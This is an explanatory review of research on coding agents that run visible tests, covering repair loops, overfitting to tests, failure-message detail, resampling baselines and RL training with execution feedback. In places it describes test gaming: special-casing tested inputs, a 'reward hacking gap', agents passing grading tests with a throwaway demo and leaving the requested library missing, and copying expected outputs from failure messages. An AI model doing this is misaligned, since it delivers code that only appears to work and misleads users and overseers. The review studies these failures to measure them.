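# Test feedback for coding agents: when running visible tests improves code, when it causes overfitting, and how much failure detail to reveal

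## What happens when a coding agent runs tests it can see?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to open, search and edit files and run commands. The scaffold is the program that gives the model these tools, carries out its commands and returns the output as text. Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds in *Inside the Scaffold*. The scaffolds differ a great deal, but wherever the model chooses its own next step, it can read, search, edit and execute code.

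An agent that can execute code can run tests. A software test calls a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers run tests to find out whether a change works, and an agent can do the same. It runs a test, reads the failure, changes the code, and runs the test again. Execution feedback is whatever the agent sees after a run.

When a coding agent runs tests it can see, it can revise its code until they pass. The resulting code may be correct, or it may only pass those tests. A test checks a handful of inputs, but the person who asked for the code wants it to work on all of them. Test overfitting occurs when code passes the tests that guided its development but fails other tests of the same requirement.

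### One episode, step by step

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the submitted code. Take an invented case. A small repository (a project's folder of code, with its history) contains this function in a file called `scores.py`:

```python
def highest(scores):
    best = scores[0]
    for s in scores:
        if s > best:
            best = s
    return best
```

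A user files a request: `highest` should return the largest number in a list or tuple, and `None` if there are no numbers in it, but at the moment it crashes on an empty list. The repository has a test file, `test_scores.py`, and the user has added a second test to it:

```python
from scores import highest

def test_typical_list():
    assert highest([3, 9, 4]) == 9

def test_empty_list():
    assert highest([]) is None
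```

The agent reads the request and opens the function. The line with `scores[0]` crashes when the list is empty, so the agent changes it to `best = 0`. It then runs `pytest test_scores.py`, which uses the Python test runner pytest. The crash is gone and the first test passes, but the second fails because the function now returns 0 for an empty list instead of the `None` the user wanted. The agent reads this result, revises the function, runs the tests again, sees both pass and submits. After the agent submits, a separate program called a grader runs its own tests on the code.

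*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, in which an agent inspects code, proposes a patch, runs tests and revises. In the public records the paper examines, agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. The model usually decides when to run something, but in Aider, one of the tools in Rombaut's comparison, the scaffold runs the tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a fixed number of times.

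### Four kinds of test

The user's empty-list test is a visible test because the agent can get its result while it works. A test can be visible in this sense even if the agent can't read its code.

Some visible tests come from examples in the task description. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Some of the problem descriptions include sample calls with their answers, which an agent can run as tests. Other visible tests are already in the repository and mostly guard against regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that repair in a real repository often begins without a test for the new problem.

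The agent, or another model working with it, can then write a test based on the task description. This is called a self-written test. If the user had attached no test, the agent might have written `assert highest([]) is None`. But the same misreading of the task can shape both the code and the test. If the agent thought an empty list should give 0, it would write a test that checks for 0, and its incorrect code would pass.

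Experimenters grade the submitted code with hidden tests that the agent cannot access while it works. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) copied the hidden tests into the workspace only after the agent had stopped. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives an agent 20 requests in a row on one repository, runs the grader in a separate container, and never shows the agent the results. In the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), an agent that fails a stage continues from its own faulty code without being told that it failed.

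"Visible" and "hidden" describe an agent's access to a test, so the same test can be either. Once an agent has used a test during development, that test no longer counts as unseen validation. Papers use the words differently. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, call a test hidden even when their repair loop reports between attempts that "a hidden test failed". By the definition above, that test is visible, though the loop reveals very little detail about the failure.

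Benchmarks built from real repositories divide the grading tests into two groups. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, together with the changes that resolved them, and ran the developers' tests on the code before and after each change. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and passes after it, while a pass-to-pass test passes both times. They started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept 2,294 tasks, each with at least one fail-to-pass test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that fail-to-pass tests check that a change solves the problem, pass-to-pass tests check that it has broken nothing else, and both must pass. Only 40% of the tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test, while a median of 51 other tests check existing behaviour.

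In the example, `test_empty_list` is a fail-to-pass test and `test_typical_list` is a pass-to-pass test. A test that `highest([-5, -2])` equals -2 would also be pass-to-pass, because the original function gets this right. The agent's first edit gets it wrong, which neither visible test can detect. The edit starts `best` at 0, and no negative number exceeds 0, so the function returns 0.

### One failure at five levels of detail

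Failure detail is how much the feedback reveals about a failure. The scaffold could report the failed run after the first edit in at least five ways.

The least detailed failure message is the single word "fail". A more detailed one also includes the name of the failed test. An agent can infer the input from a descriptive name like `test_empty_list`, but not from `test_2`. A third version gives the input `[]`, the expected output `None`, and the function's actual output, 0.

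A fourth version is the traceback, a listing of the calls in progress when the error occurred. In pytest's layout it looks like this:

```
    def test_empty_list():
>       assert highest([]) is None
E       assert 0 is None
E        +  where 0 = highest([])

test_scores.py:7: AssertionError
```

The last line gives a location in the test file, but the fault is in `scores.py`. The original crash's traceback would have ended at line 2 of `scores.py`, where the problem was. Adnan and Kuhn explain that a crash usually occurs close to when something first goes wrong, whereas an assertion fails only after a wrong value has reached the output. A failed assertion's traceback therefore ends at the same line of the test wherever the fault lies.

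Finally there is the execution trace, a record of the values that variables took, line by line, during the run. Adnan and Kuhn write these values into the program as comments. Done that way, the failed run looks roughly like this:

```python
def highest(scores):      # scores = []
    best = 0              # best = 0
    for s in scores:      # no iterations
        if s > best:      # not reached
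            best = s      # not reached
    return best           # returns 0
```

It is now clear where the 0 comes from. Most of the other levels can be set with pytest options, which can print test names, cut each failure to one line or omit tracebacks. By default, pytest truncates long comparisons at 8 lines or 640 characters. It can also print local variables in a traceback, but that would not help here because `highest` had already returned when the assertion failed.

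For a fixed program and test, the position of the fault determines the trace, the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict. Write L for the faulty line, τ for the trace, y for the returned value and b for the verdict. Adnan and Kuhn then get

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I measures, in bits, how far one quantity narrows down another. A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. The inequality limits what a trace could add, and a model may not manage to use all of it.

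It also concerns only where the fault is. The input and expected value give information about what the code should do, which a trace does not add because it records what the faulty program did.

### Two ways to make the test pass

Suppose the agent has seen the expected and actual values. It might now write this:

```python
def highest(scores):
    if not scores:
        return None
    best = scores[0]
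    for s in scores:
        if s > best:
            best = s
    return best
```

This version is correct. But the agent could instead add only the first two lines and keep its own `best = 0`, the one line where the two versions differ. Both visible tests would pass and the empty list would give `None`, but `highest([-5, -2])` would still return 0.

The second version applies a sensible rule to empty inputs and leaves a fault that the tests don't cover, but it isn't cheating. Special-casing is cruder because the code checks for particular test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. For example, an agent could have written `if scores == []: return None`, which matches the tested input but misses an empty tuple.

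### Feedback and reward

The model receives all five reports as text during the episode and may act on them in its next edit. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, do not change.

In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, or episode, and adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The model doesn't need to see this score, called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. The reward environment consists of the task, the sandbox where the code runs, the tools, the feedback and the grader.

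The same test can provide feedback and count towards the reward, because each run produces both a message and a result. The scaffold can show the model the message straight away, and the training program can count the result at the end. In *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), public tests supply feedback between attempts and then count towards the reward alongside private tests.

Using the same tests for feedback and reward matters when the tests are incomplete. If the reward for the `highest` task came only from the two visible tests, the correct version, the version with `best = 0` and the special-cased version would all earn full reward, and training would reinforce them equally. A reward that misses these errors affects what the model does on later tasks, whereas a misleading test message affects only one episode.

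### What the measures count

The standard measure for work in repositories is the resolved rate, which is the share of issues for which the submitted change passes all the official hidden tests. A change that fails even one of these tests counts as unresolved.

For short programs, researchers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

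1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 comes to about 53%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Extra attempts greatly improve the chance of success, even without feedback. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent running GPT-4 resolved 17.94% of a set of repository issues in a single run on average, and 32.67% in at least one of six runs. Both systems are long out of date, but it is still true that an agent given five rounds of repair has also had five more chances to succeed by luck. A fair comparison is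 with resampling, which uses the same budget for fresh, independent attempts. Resampling requires a way to choose which attempt to submit, and visible tests can filter the attempts without the model reading any failures.

The visible-hidden gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) call this the "reward hacking gap" in *SpecBench*. They insist that hidden tests add no requirement beyond the specification, because otherwise even a program that followed the specification would show a gap. The gap also opens when an agent makes an honest mistake that the visible tests miss, so the name doesn't fit every case.

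Suppose the grader for `highest` has four hidden tests: an empty tuple, `[-5, -2]`, `(-7,)` and `(2, 8)`. The request covers them all.

| Version of `highest` | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | −25 | no |
| First edit, `best = 0` | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 25 | no |
| `best = 0`, special case for `[]` | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 75 | no |
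| `best = 0`, rule for empty inputs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 50 | no |
| Correct fix | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 | yes |

The version that adds a rule for empty inputs passes one more hidden test than the first edit, so reading the failure helped, yet the gap doubled. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that feedback made the code worse. The resolved rate is the same for both versions.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. In one SWE-bench task that OpenAI describes, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its parameters, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had developers screen the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but some flawed tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, which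 found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) searched for tests that require more than the task description does. It flagged 13% of the Verified tasks that developers expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those they expected to take over an hour. A hidden-test failure on a hard task may therefore come from a flawed test. Comparing two kinds of feedback on the same tasks reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a visible test can also reveal an unstated requirement that the hidden tests share.

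### Two hypotheses

An agent that sees `assert 0 is None` could work out that 0 is a bad starting value, since the function returns it even when no score supports it, and then fix the function correctly. Or it could learn only that this particular input should return `None`.

One hypothesis is that test failures carry information about the requirement. If so, an agent that reads them should pass more hidden tests than one that spends the same budget on resampling. The rival hypothesis is that failures carry information mainly about the test. In that case, the visible pass rate should rise with each round of revision while the hidden pass rate lags behind, and more failure detail might just give the agent more to copy. Both hypotheses could be true, but for different tasks or models.

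There is some initial support for the ideas that visible tests tell agents what a task requires and that agents can pass them without building what was asked for. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, the researchers deleted every existing test file before the agents started, because repository tests "often spell out the conventions a task relies on". In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the grading tests while they worked passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library they had been asked for unused or missing. Agents without the tests did not deliver a complete library either.

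## Does reading a failed test beat simply trying again on short programs?

The two hypotheses are easiest to compare on short programs, because each attempt takes little compute. Researchers can show one copy of a model its failure, let another copy start afresh, and count how many problems each solves. Many use HumanEval or MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). MBPP is a collection of small Python tasks with three tests each.

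### The first repair loops, in 2023

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging, which needs no training, only a prompt with a few worked examples. The model writes a program, and a harness runs it on the visible tests. The model then explains its own code line by line. The explanation and test results go back into the prompt, and the model writes a new version. The loop ends when the program seems right or after ten turns, although most successful repairs took three or fewer.

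On MBPP, the model saw one of the three tests for each problem. Test results raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.8% to 80.6% and Codex's from 61.4% to 69.4%. On TransCoder, a set of C++ functions to translate into Python, the model saw all ten tests used to grade each function. Test results and explanations raised GPT-4's accuracy there from 77.3% to 90.4%. The MBPP gain is smaller but is stronger evidence that the code improved, because the two hidden tests could catch code that fitted only the visible one.

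Much of the gain on MBPP didn't depend on the details of the failure. GPT-4 reached 78.8% when it was told only whether its code was correct. The details mattered more on TransCoder, where GPT-4 reached 80.9% with only that verdict and 88.8% with test results.

These figures also compare a loop of up to eleven programs with a single program. In another experiment in the same paper, Codex wrote ten independent programs for each MBPP problem. The researchers discarded those that failed the visible test and picked the one with the most common output from the rest. This solved 72.2% of the problems without debugging, compared with 70.8% for the best form of debugging from a single program. Debugging the selected program then added 3.4 points, less than half the gain debugging had shown when it started from a single program.

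In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model responds to a failed attempt by writing a short reflection on what went wrong, and its next attempt starts with that reflection in the prompt. The model writes up to six tests itself and stops when its code passes them. It never sees the benchmark's own tests.

With Reflexion, GPT-4 solved 91.0% of HumanEval problems, up from 80.1%. On MBPP, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because its self-written tests missed too many errors. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

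Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of Reflexion and tested it on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with the full method. With tests but no written reflection, it still solved 60%, and with reflection but no tests, it solved 52%. GPT-4 seems to have needed both a reliable sign of failure and a diagnosis to improve, though the 68% and 52% scores each differ from the single-attempt score by only four problems. A weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

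### What the extra attempts are worth

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that repair often has little or no advantage when resampling gets the same budget. They let a model write n initial programs and then m repairs of each failed one, and they compared the result with

k = n + n × m

fresh programs from the same model.

An invented example shows why the split between n and m matters. Suppose a model has a budget of six programs and a 20% chance of solving a problem with each fresh one. Half of its failed programs are near misses, and each attempt to repair one works half the time. The other half rest on a wrong idea, and the model never repairs them. A repair therefore works 25% of the time on average, slightly more often than a fresh program.

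| Use of the budget | Calculation | Chance of a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Six fresh programs | 1 − 0.8⁶ | 73.8% |
| Three fresh programs, one repair of each | 1 − (0.8 × 0.75)³ | 78.4% |
| One fresh program, five repairs of it | 1 − 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵) | 58.8% |

All three are far above the 20% for a single attempt. But five repairs of one program do much worse than resampling, even though the average repair is better than the average fresh program. If the first program is based on a wrong idea, all five repairs are wasted.

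Olausson and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern when they ran GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of interview and competition questions. Ten initial programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh ones. GPT-4 gained at most 8% from repair over resampling in any setting, and GPT-3.5 gained only marginally, when it had many initial programs. Counting tokens instead of programs didn't change the overall trends.

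They suspected that the models were bad at working out what was wrong, so they had a stronger model write the diagnosis and a weaker one write the repair. At every budget, the weaker model did better this way than when it diagnosed its own failures or simply tried again. They also recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the humans'. The failure message was the same in both cases, so a good part of the benefit of reading a failed test depends on how well the reader diagnoses the fault.

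This experiment can't show whether the repairs overfit the tests. Every test was visible, and the same tests judged the final code, so a repair that fitted only those tests would have counted as a success.

### Taking the feedback apart

A repair prompt usually combines the failed code, the test results, and an instruction to try again. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated them using a placebo, text that looks like feedback but carries no information about the failure.

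The three models, two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and one of DeepSeek-Coder, were very small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the original benchmarks. İşcan used the original tests as visible tests and the added ones as hidden tests. He kept 290 problem-model pairs in which the model had already failed the visible tests in all eight attempts.

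Each unit went through five conditions, or arms, with four new programs in each. The "facts" were up to six failed visible tests, written out as inputs and outputs. The failed code was whichever program had passed the most visible tests so far. For the placebo, İşcan replaced the facts with the same number of generic remarks about requirements and kept the code, the instruction and the layout. A unit counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

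| What the prompt added to the task | Units that passed visible tests | Units solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 42 | 26 |
| Failed code and facts | 35 | 26 |
| Facts alone | 23 | 15 |
| Failed code and placebo text | 15 | 11 |
| Failed code alone | 13 | 8 |

Showing a model only its failed code was the worst option. Resampling solved 25 units that this approach missed and missed only 7 that it solved. Adding the facts about the failures closed the whole gap, while adding placebo text closed little of it. With the facts, the model solved 22 units that it missed with the placebo text, and missed 7 that it solved with the placebo text, so the content of the failures seemed to matter.

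Yet all that information only brought the models back up to the level of resampling. The tie is worse for repair than it looks, because İşcan had selected units on which eight fresh attempts had failed, which should have put resampling at a disadvantage. However, code with facts and resampling each solved twenty units that the other did not.

The table also shows no sign that seeing the expected outputs led these models to overfit to them, though the numbers are small. Of the units that passed the visible tests, 74% also passed the hidden ones in the arm with code and facts, compared with 62% under resampling.

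İşcan later added a sixth arm, which told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one but showed no code. The model solved 23 units, close to the resampling result, so the instruction probably did not cause the worse results. The failed code is the more likely cause, although including it also made the prompt about three times as long. The evidence that the facts help is weaker, because on a separate sample of 60 units the placebo text did slightly better than the facts, by three units to one.

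A month later, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reported a similar comparison on all 378 MBPP+ problems, with larger versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and up to eight retries after a failure. At 1.5 billion parameters, resampling reached 74.9% and test feedback 68.8%. At 3 billion the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%, and at 7 billion the two were statistically tied. Feedback with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value never did significantly better than a notice that the program was incorrect.

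İşcan and Verma agree that a very small model does badly when it is shown its own failed code, but they disagree about whether test results help it. They used different problems (İşcan's had all gone unsolved in eight attempts) and different messages, which listed up to six failures in one study and a single failure in the other. Because the result reversed in İşcan's second sample, it is safer to assume that models of this size gain little from failure details.

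Verma also found that models often copied their failed code, an effect the paper calls anchoring. When the model could see its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Asking for a written diagnosis first, as in Reflexion, weakened the effect but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling.

Whether test feedback appears to help depends on the control. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher with test feedback than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with resampling.

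### What a failure can and cannot teach

A coding agent can use test results to pick the best of several finished programs, or add them to the prompt to guide the next program. *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) treats the first use as estimating how likely each program is to be correct, and the second as an approximate form of Thompson sampling, a strategy for repeated choices with unknown payoffs. A Thompson sampler picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given everything observed so far. Each failed test changes those probabilities, and the model's next program is, in effect, a draw from the updated ones.

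Menet and colleagues split the value of a solution into two parts. Running code reveals the observable part, such as whether the syntax is valid, how a library behaves and whether a program agrees with a given test. The hidden part is whether program and test match what the user wanted. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible solution, added up over T rounds, and they prove that

expected regret ≤ β√(C·T·γ) + T·Δ.

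Here γ is the most that T observations could reveal about the observable part, and β and C depend on the set-up. The first term grows more slowly than T, so its contribution to the average regret per round shrinks as the agent keeps testing. The second term adds Δ in every round, where Δ is the loss that would remain even if the agent had all the information execution could reveal.

An agent can learn about a requirement from execution feedback only if somebody has put that requirement into the test. Suppose the user had never said what `highest` should return for an empty list. The agent could run its code a thousand times and learn only what the code returns. A test from the user that expects `None` would supply the missing requirement. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards and a model that behaves like a Thompson sampler, which are large idealisations, but this point doesn't depend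 on them.

The experiments fit this account, at least for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. It worked through ten rounds on three benchmarks: hard tasks that use many software libraries (BigCodeBenchHard), quantum programming (QiskitHumanEvalSim) and puzzles (LeetCodeDataset). In one version it received reports from the grading tests, and in another only reports from tests it had written.

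| Problems solved | BigCodeBenchHard | QiskitHumanEvalSim | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh program | 27.4% | 52.7% | 18.6% |
| At least one of ten fresh programs | 46.4% | 67.8% | 28.6% |
| Ten rounds, grading tests visible | 63.8% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Ten rounds, self-written tests only | 33.1% | 56.2% | 72.1% |

Repair beat resampling on all three benchmarks when the grading tests were visible. This is the clearest case of reading failures helping on short programs, though code fitted to the grading tests would count as correct. With self-written tests, the model did well only on the puzzles, whose descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs. On the other two benchmarks, picking the fresh program that passed the most self-written tests gave better results, 35.4% and 63.2%. When the researchers added descriptions of the grading tests to the quantum tasks, with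 examples where possible, the gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 points to 7.1.

Qwen3 may also have gained so much on the puzzles because ten rounds of feedback gave it a chance to do the thinking that a reasoning model does before answering. GPT-OSS-120B, which does reason at length first, solved 69.1% of the puzzles with one fresh program. Menet and colleagues also put GPT-OSS-120B and a third model, MiniMax-M2.1, through the feedback loop, and both gained much less than Qwen3, even with the grading tests visible.

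### How quickly the gains fall

Most of the improvement from repair comes in the early rounds. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four repair rounds, using error messages from the grading tests. Across the models, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, solved 63.8% of a 257-problem version of MBPP at the first attempt, and 86.8%, 91.8%, 93.4% and 93.8% after each successive repair round. Models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer.

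Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to this decline:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt).

E₀ is the share of problems that the first program solves, E(t) is the effectiveness of repair attempt t, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. On HumanEval, that was about every 0.5 attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33) and every 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). Most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fitted 13 of the models very well and three poorly.

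Resampling produces a similar curve, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that models get worse at debugging as they go on. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of half the problems in a set on any fresh attempt, and can't solve the other half at all. Its first attempt solves 30% of the problems, its second 17% of those that remain, and its third 8%. The rate falls because the remaining problems are harder, even though the model hasn't changed.

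A better test is to interrupt the repairs. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation after a few of them, so the model restarted from the problem statement. They restarted after an estimated 50% or 80% loss of effectiveness, and each of nine models improved with at least one of these thresholds. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%, while models already above 90% gained little. Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using the same benchmark, which somewhat overstates the benefit. Still, the result suggests that part of the decline comes from holding on to a failed program, as anchoring would predict.

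Repair gains also level off early for newer models and larger systems. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) reports that most gains come within three or four repair steps across several tools, tasks and models, and that the design of the loop matters more than the choice of model. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 made most of their successful self-guided repairs in the first two of five passes. After that, they tended to make similar edits to the same lines, and more reasoning generally didn't help.

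### When repair wins

Repair is most likely to work when the failed program is nearly right. Verma compared six set-ups from two model families and found that the harm from seeing failed code fell steadily as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of problems at the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Six set-ups are too few to establish a general rule, but İşcan's data show a similar pattern. Code with facts solved ten more units than resampling where the model's best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, but eight fewer where it had passed none. However, İşcan noticed this only after the experiment, and in follow-up runs on the near misses, the model's own code did no better than placebo text.

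The failure also has to give the model new information that it can understand. A test can resolve an ambiguity in the task that fresh attempts would not reliably resolve, however many the model makes. A test that only shows the code is wrong is mostly useful for choosing among candidate programs, and resampling can use it for that just as well. The evidence favours spending the budget on several independent starts with one or two repairs each, rather than on a long series of repairs to one program.

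The percentages carry over poorly to current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved all of HumanEval within about two attempts in Adnan and Kuhn's runs, which leaves no room for one method to beat another. The harm that İşcan and Verma found in very small models probably fades in current models too. All seven of Arimbur's models gained from repair, including one with 8 billion parameters, and Arimbur concludes that repair's advantage over resampling grows with the model's ability. But the weak results for GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 are a reason not to treat that as a rule, and the strongest models in these equal-budget comparisons date from 2025.

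Resampling also has an advantage on short programs because discarding an attempt wastes little work. A new attempt at a ten-line function takes only a few hundred tokens. In a repository, discarding an attempt may also mean losing the results of a long search for the right file.

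## Does reinforcement learning teach models to use test feedback?

The repair experiments on short programs kept the models' weights fixed, and showing a model its failure often helped no more than having it try again without that feedback. Gehring and colleagues suspected that models had never properly learned to use this kind of feedback. Their method, RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), trains the model as it writes code, receives test feedback and revises.

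### How RLEF works

The problems come from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition tasks. Each problem has a set of private tests and a smaller set of public tests, often only one, which also appear as examples in the problem description. The model writes a Python program, and a harness runs it on the public tests. For each failed test, the harness returns the input with the expected and actual outputs, a traceback, or a notice that the program ran out of time or memory, and then prompts the model to try again. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has written three programs.

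The last program receives a reward of +1 if it passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2, and a further penalty grows as the model's outputs become less like those it produced before training.

The training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Alongside the policy it trains a value function, a network that reads the conversation so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage of response t is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction:

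A(t) = R(t) + R(t+1) + … + R(T) − V(t).

Suppose the value function predicts −0.4 before the first program and −0.6 after that program fails, and the second program then passes every test. Ignoring the small penalties, the advantages are 1.4 and 1.6, so PPO makes both responses more likely, and the failed program gets credit for the later success. A solution earns the same final reward on the third attempt as on the first.

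Gehring and colleagues kept the private tests out of the feedback for two reasons. If the same tests supplied both feedback and reward, a model could earn the reward by copying the expected outputs from a failure message into its next program. Running the full suite after every attempt would also be slow. Some later methods do use the same tests for both purposes in training. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), for example, describes a self-distillation method that takes both feedback and reward from public tests.

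### Better programs or better revision?

After training, Llama 3.1 70B solved 40.1% of the test problems within three attempts, up from 27.4%. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. The models may have become better at revising their programs, or only at writing them in the first place. Gehring and colleagues also scored each model on three programs written independently, without feedback, which makes it possible to distinguish these explanations.

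| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs with feedback | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 11.8% | 10.5% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.7% | 16.0% | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 26.2% | 27.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 30.3% | 40.1% | +9.8 |

Training raised the 70B model's score on independent programs by 4.1 points and its score with feedback by 12.7. Better programming alone would have raised both scores by about the same amount, so the other 8.6 points come from how the model uses its earlier attempts and the messages about them. The 8B model got slightly worse at independent programs, so its whole gain came from revision.

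Gehring and colleagues drew the independent programs at a low temperature, which makes samples vary less. This may have put those programs at a disadvantage, since three near-copies are a poor use of three attempts. But when they ran larger budgets at a high temperature, the trained models still did better with three or five turns of feedback than with independent programs.

The pattern doesn't hold on HumanEval+, where training raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0% to 80.4% and its score on independent programs, written without feedback, from 73.2% to 78.6%. Feedback added 1.8 points both before and after training.

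A model might benefit from seeing its failed program just by writing a different one next, without using the test feedback. To check this, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from a wrong program for an unrelated problem, but still ended the conversation if a program passed the real public tests. The models repaired far fewer programs, and the drop grew with the number of turns. Yet the chance that at least one of ten conversations would succeed fell only slightly. The trained models evidently use the feedback, and when it is useless they still try a variety of programs. Before training, they often resubmitted the same program, which is the anchoring that Verma measured.

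The messages mattered during training too. An 8B model trained without them scored only 10.9%, barely above its starting score, although this version also removed the rule that ended an episode once the public tests passed. Imitation didn't work either: when Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on 313,639 successful conversations, it scored 27.2%. But after ordinary reinforcement learning on single programs, the 70B model scored 32.9% with feedback, so it learned some of the skill without practicing in the feedback loop.

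In these experiments, the models learned almost nothing about the requirement from the feedback, because the problem description already contained the public tests. The feedback did show what their programs had done, but a model can partly predict that without running the code. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models in a similar loop and then had them predict their programs' outputs on the public tests instead of running the code. The results were only a little worse than with real execution. Much of what models learn from RLEF may therefore be how to check a program against known examples and act on a mismatch.

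### Which attempt deserves the credit?

RLEF is expensive. Training took about 20 hours on 288 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, proposed a simpler method called μCode. They start from the observation that whether a program is correct depends on the problem alone, and not on the attempts that came before it. However bad the last program was, the next one can be perfect. They call such a task one-step recoverable. In symbols, the advantage of writing program y for problem x, for a model that plays perfectly afterwards, is

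A*(x, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′),

where y′ ranges over all possible programs. With rewards of 0 and 1, a mistake costs at most one point and does no lasting damage, so there is no need to work out which turn deserves credit for a later success.

μCode therefore replaces reinforcement learning with imitation. The model works through problems with test feedback, and a second model, the verifier, learns from the results to score programs. For each problem, μCode finds the program with the highest score and trains the model to write it at every turn, whatever came before. It then repeats the cycle with the improved model.

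Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 374 MBPP problems and allowed three turns. With one program per turn, each model improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other. The larger model rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. The smaller model fell from 38.9% to 37.9% on MBPP but rose from 29.3% to 35.4% on HumanEval.

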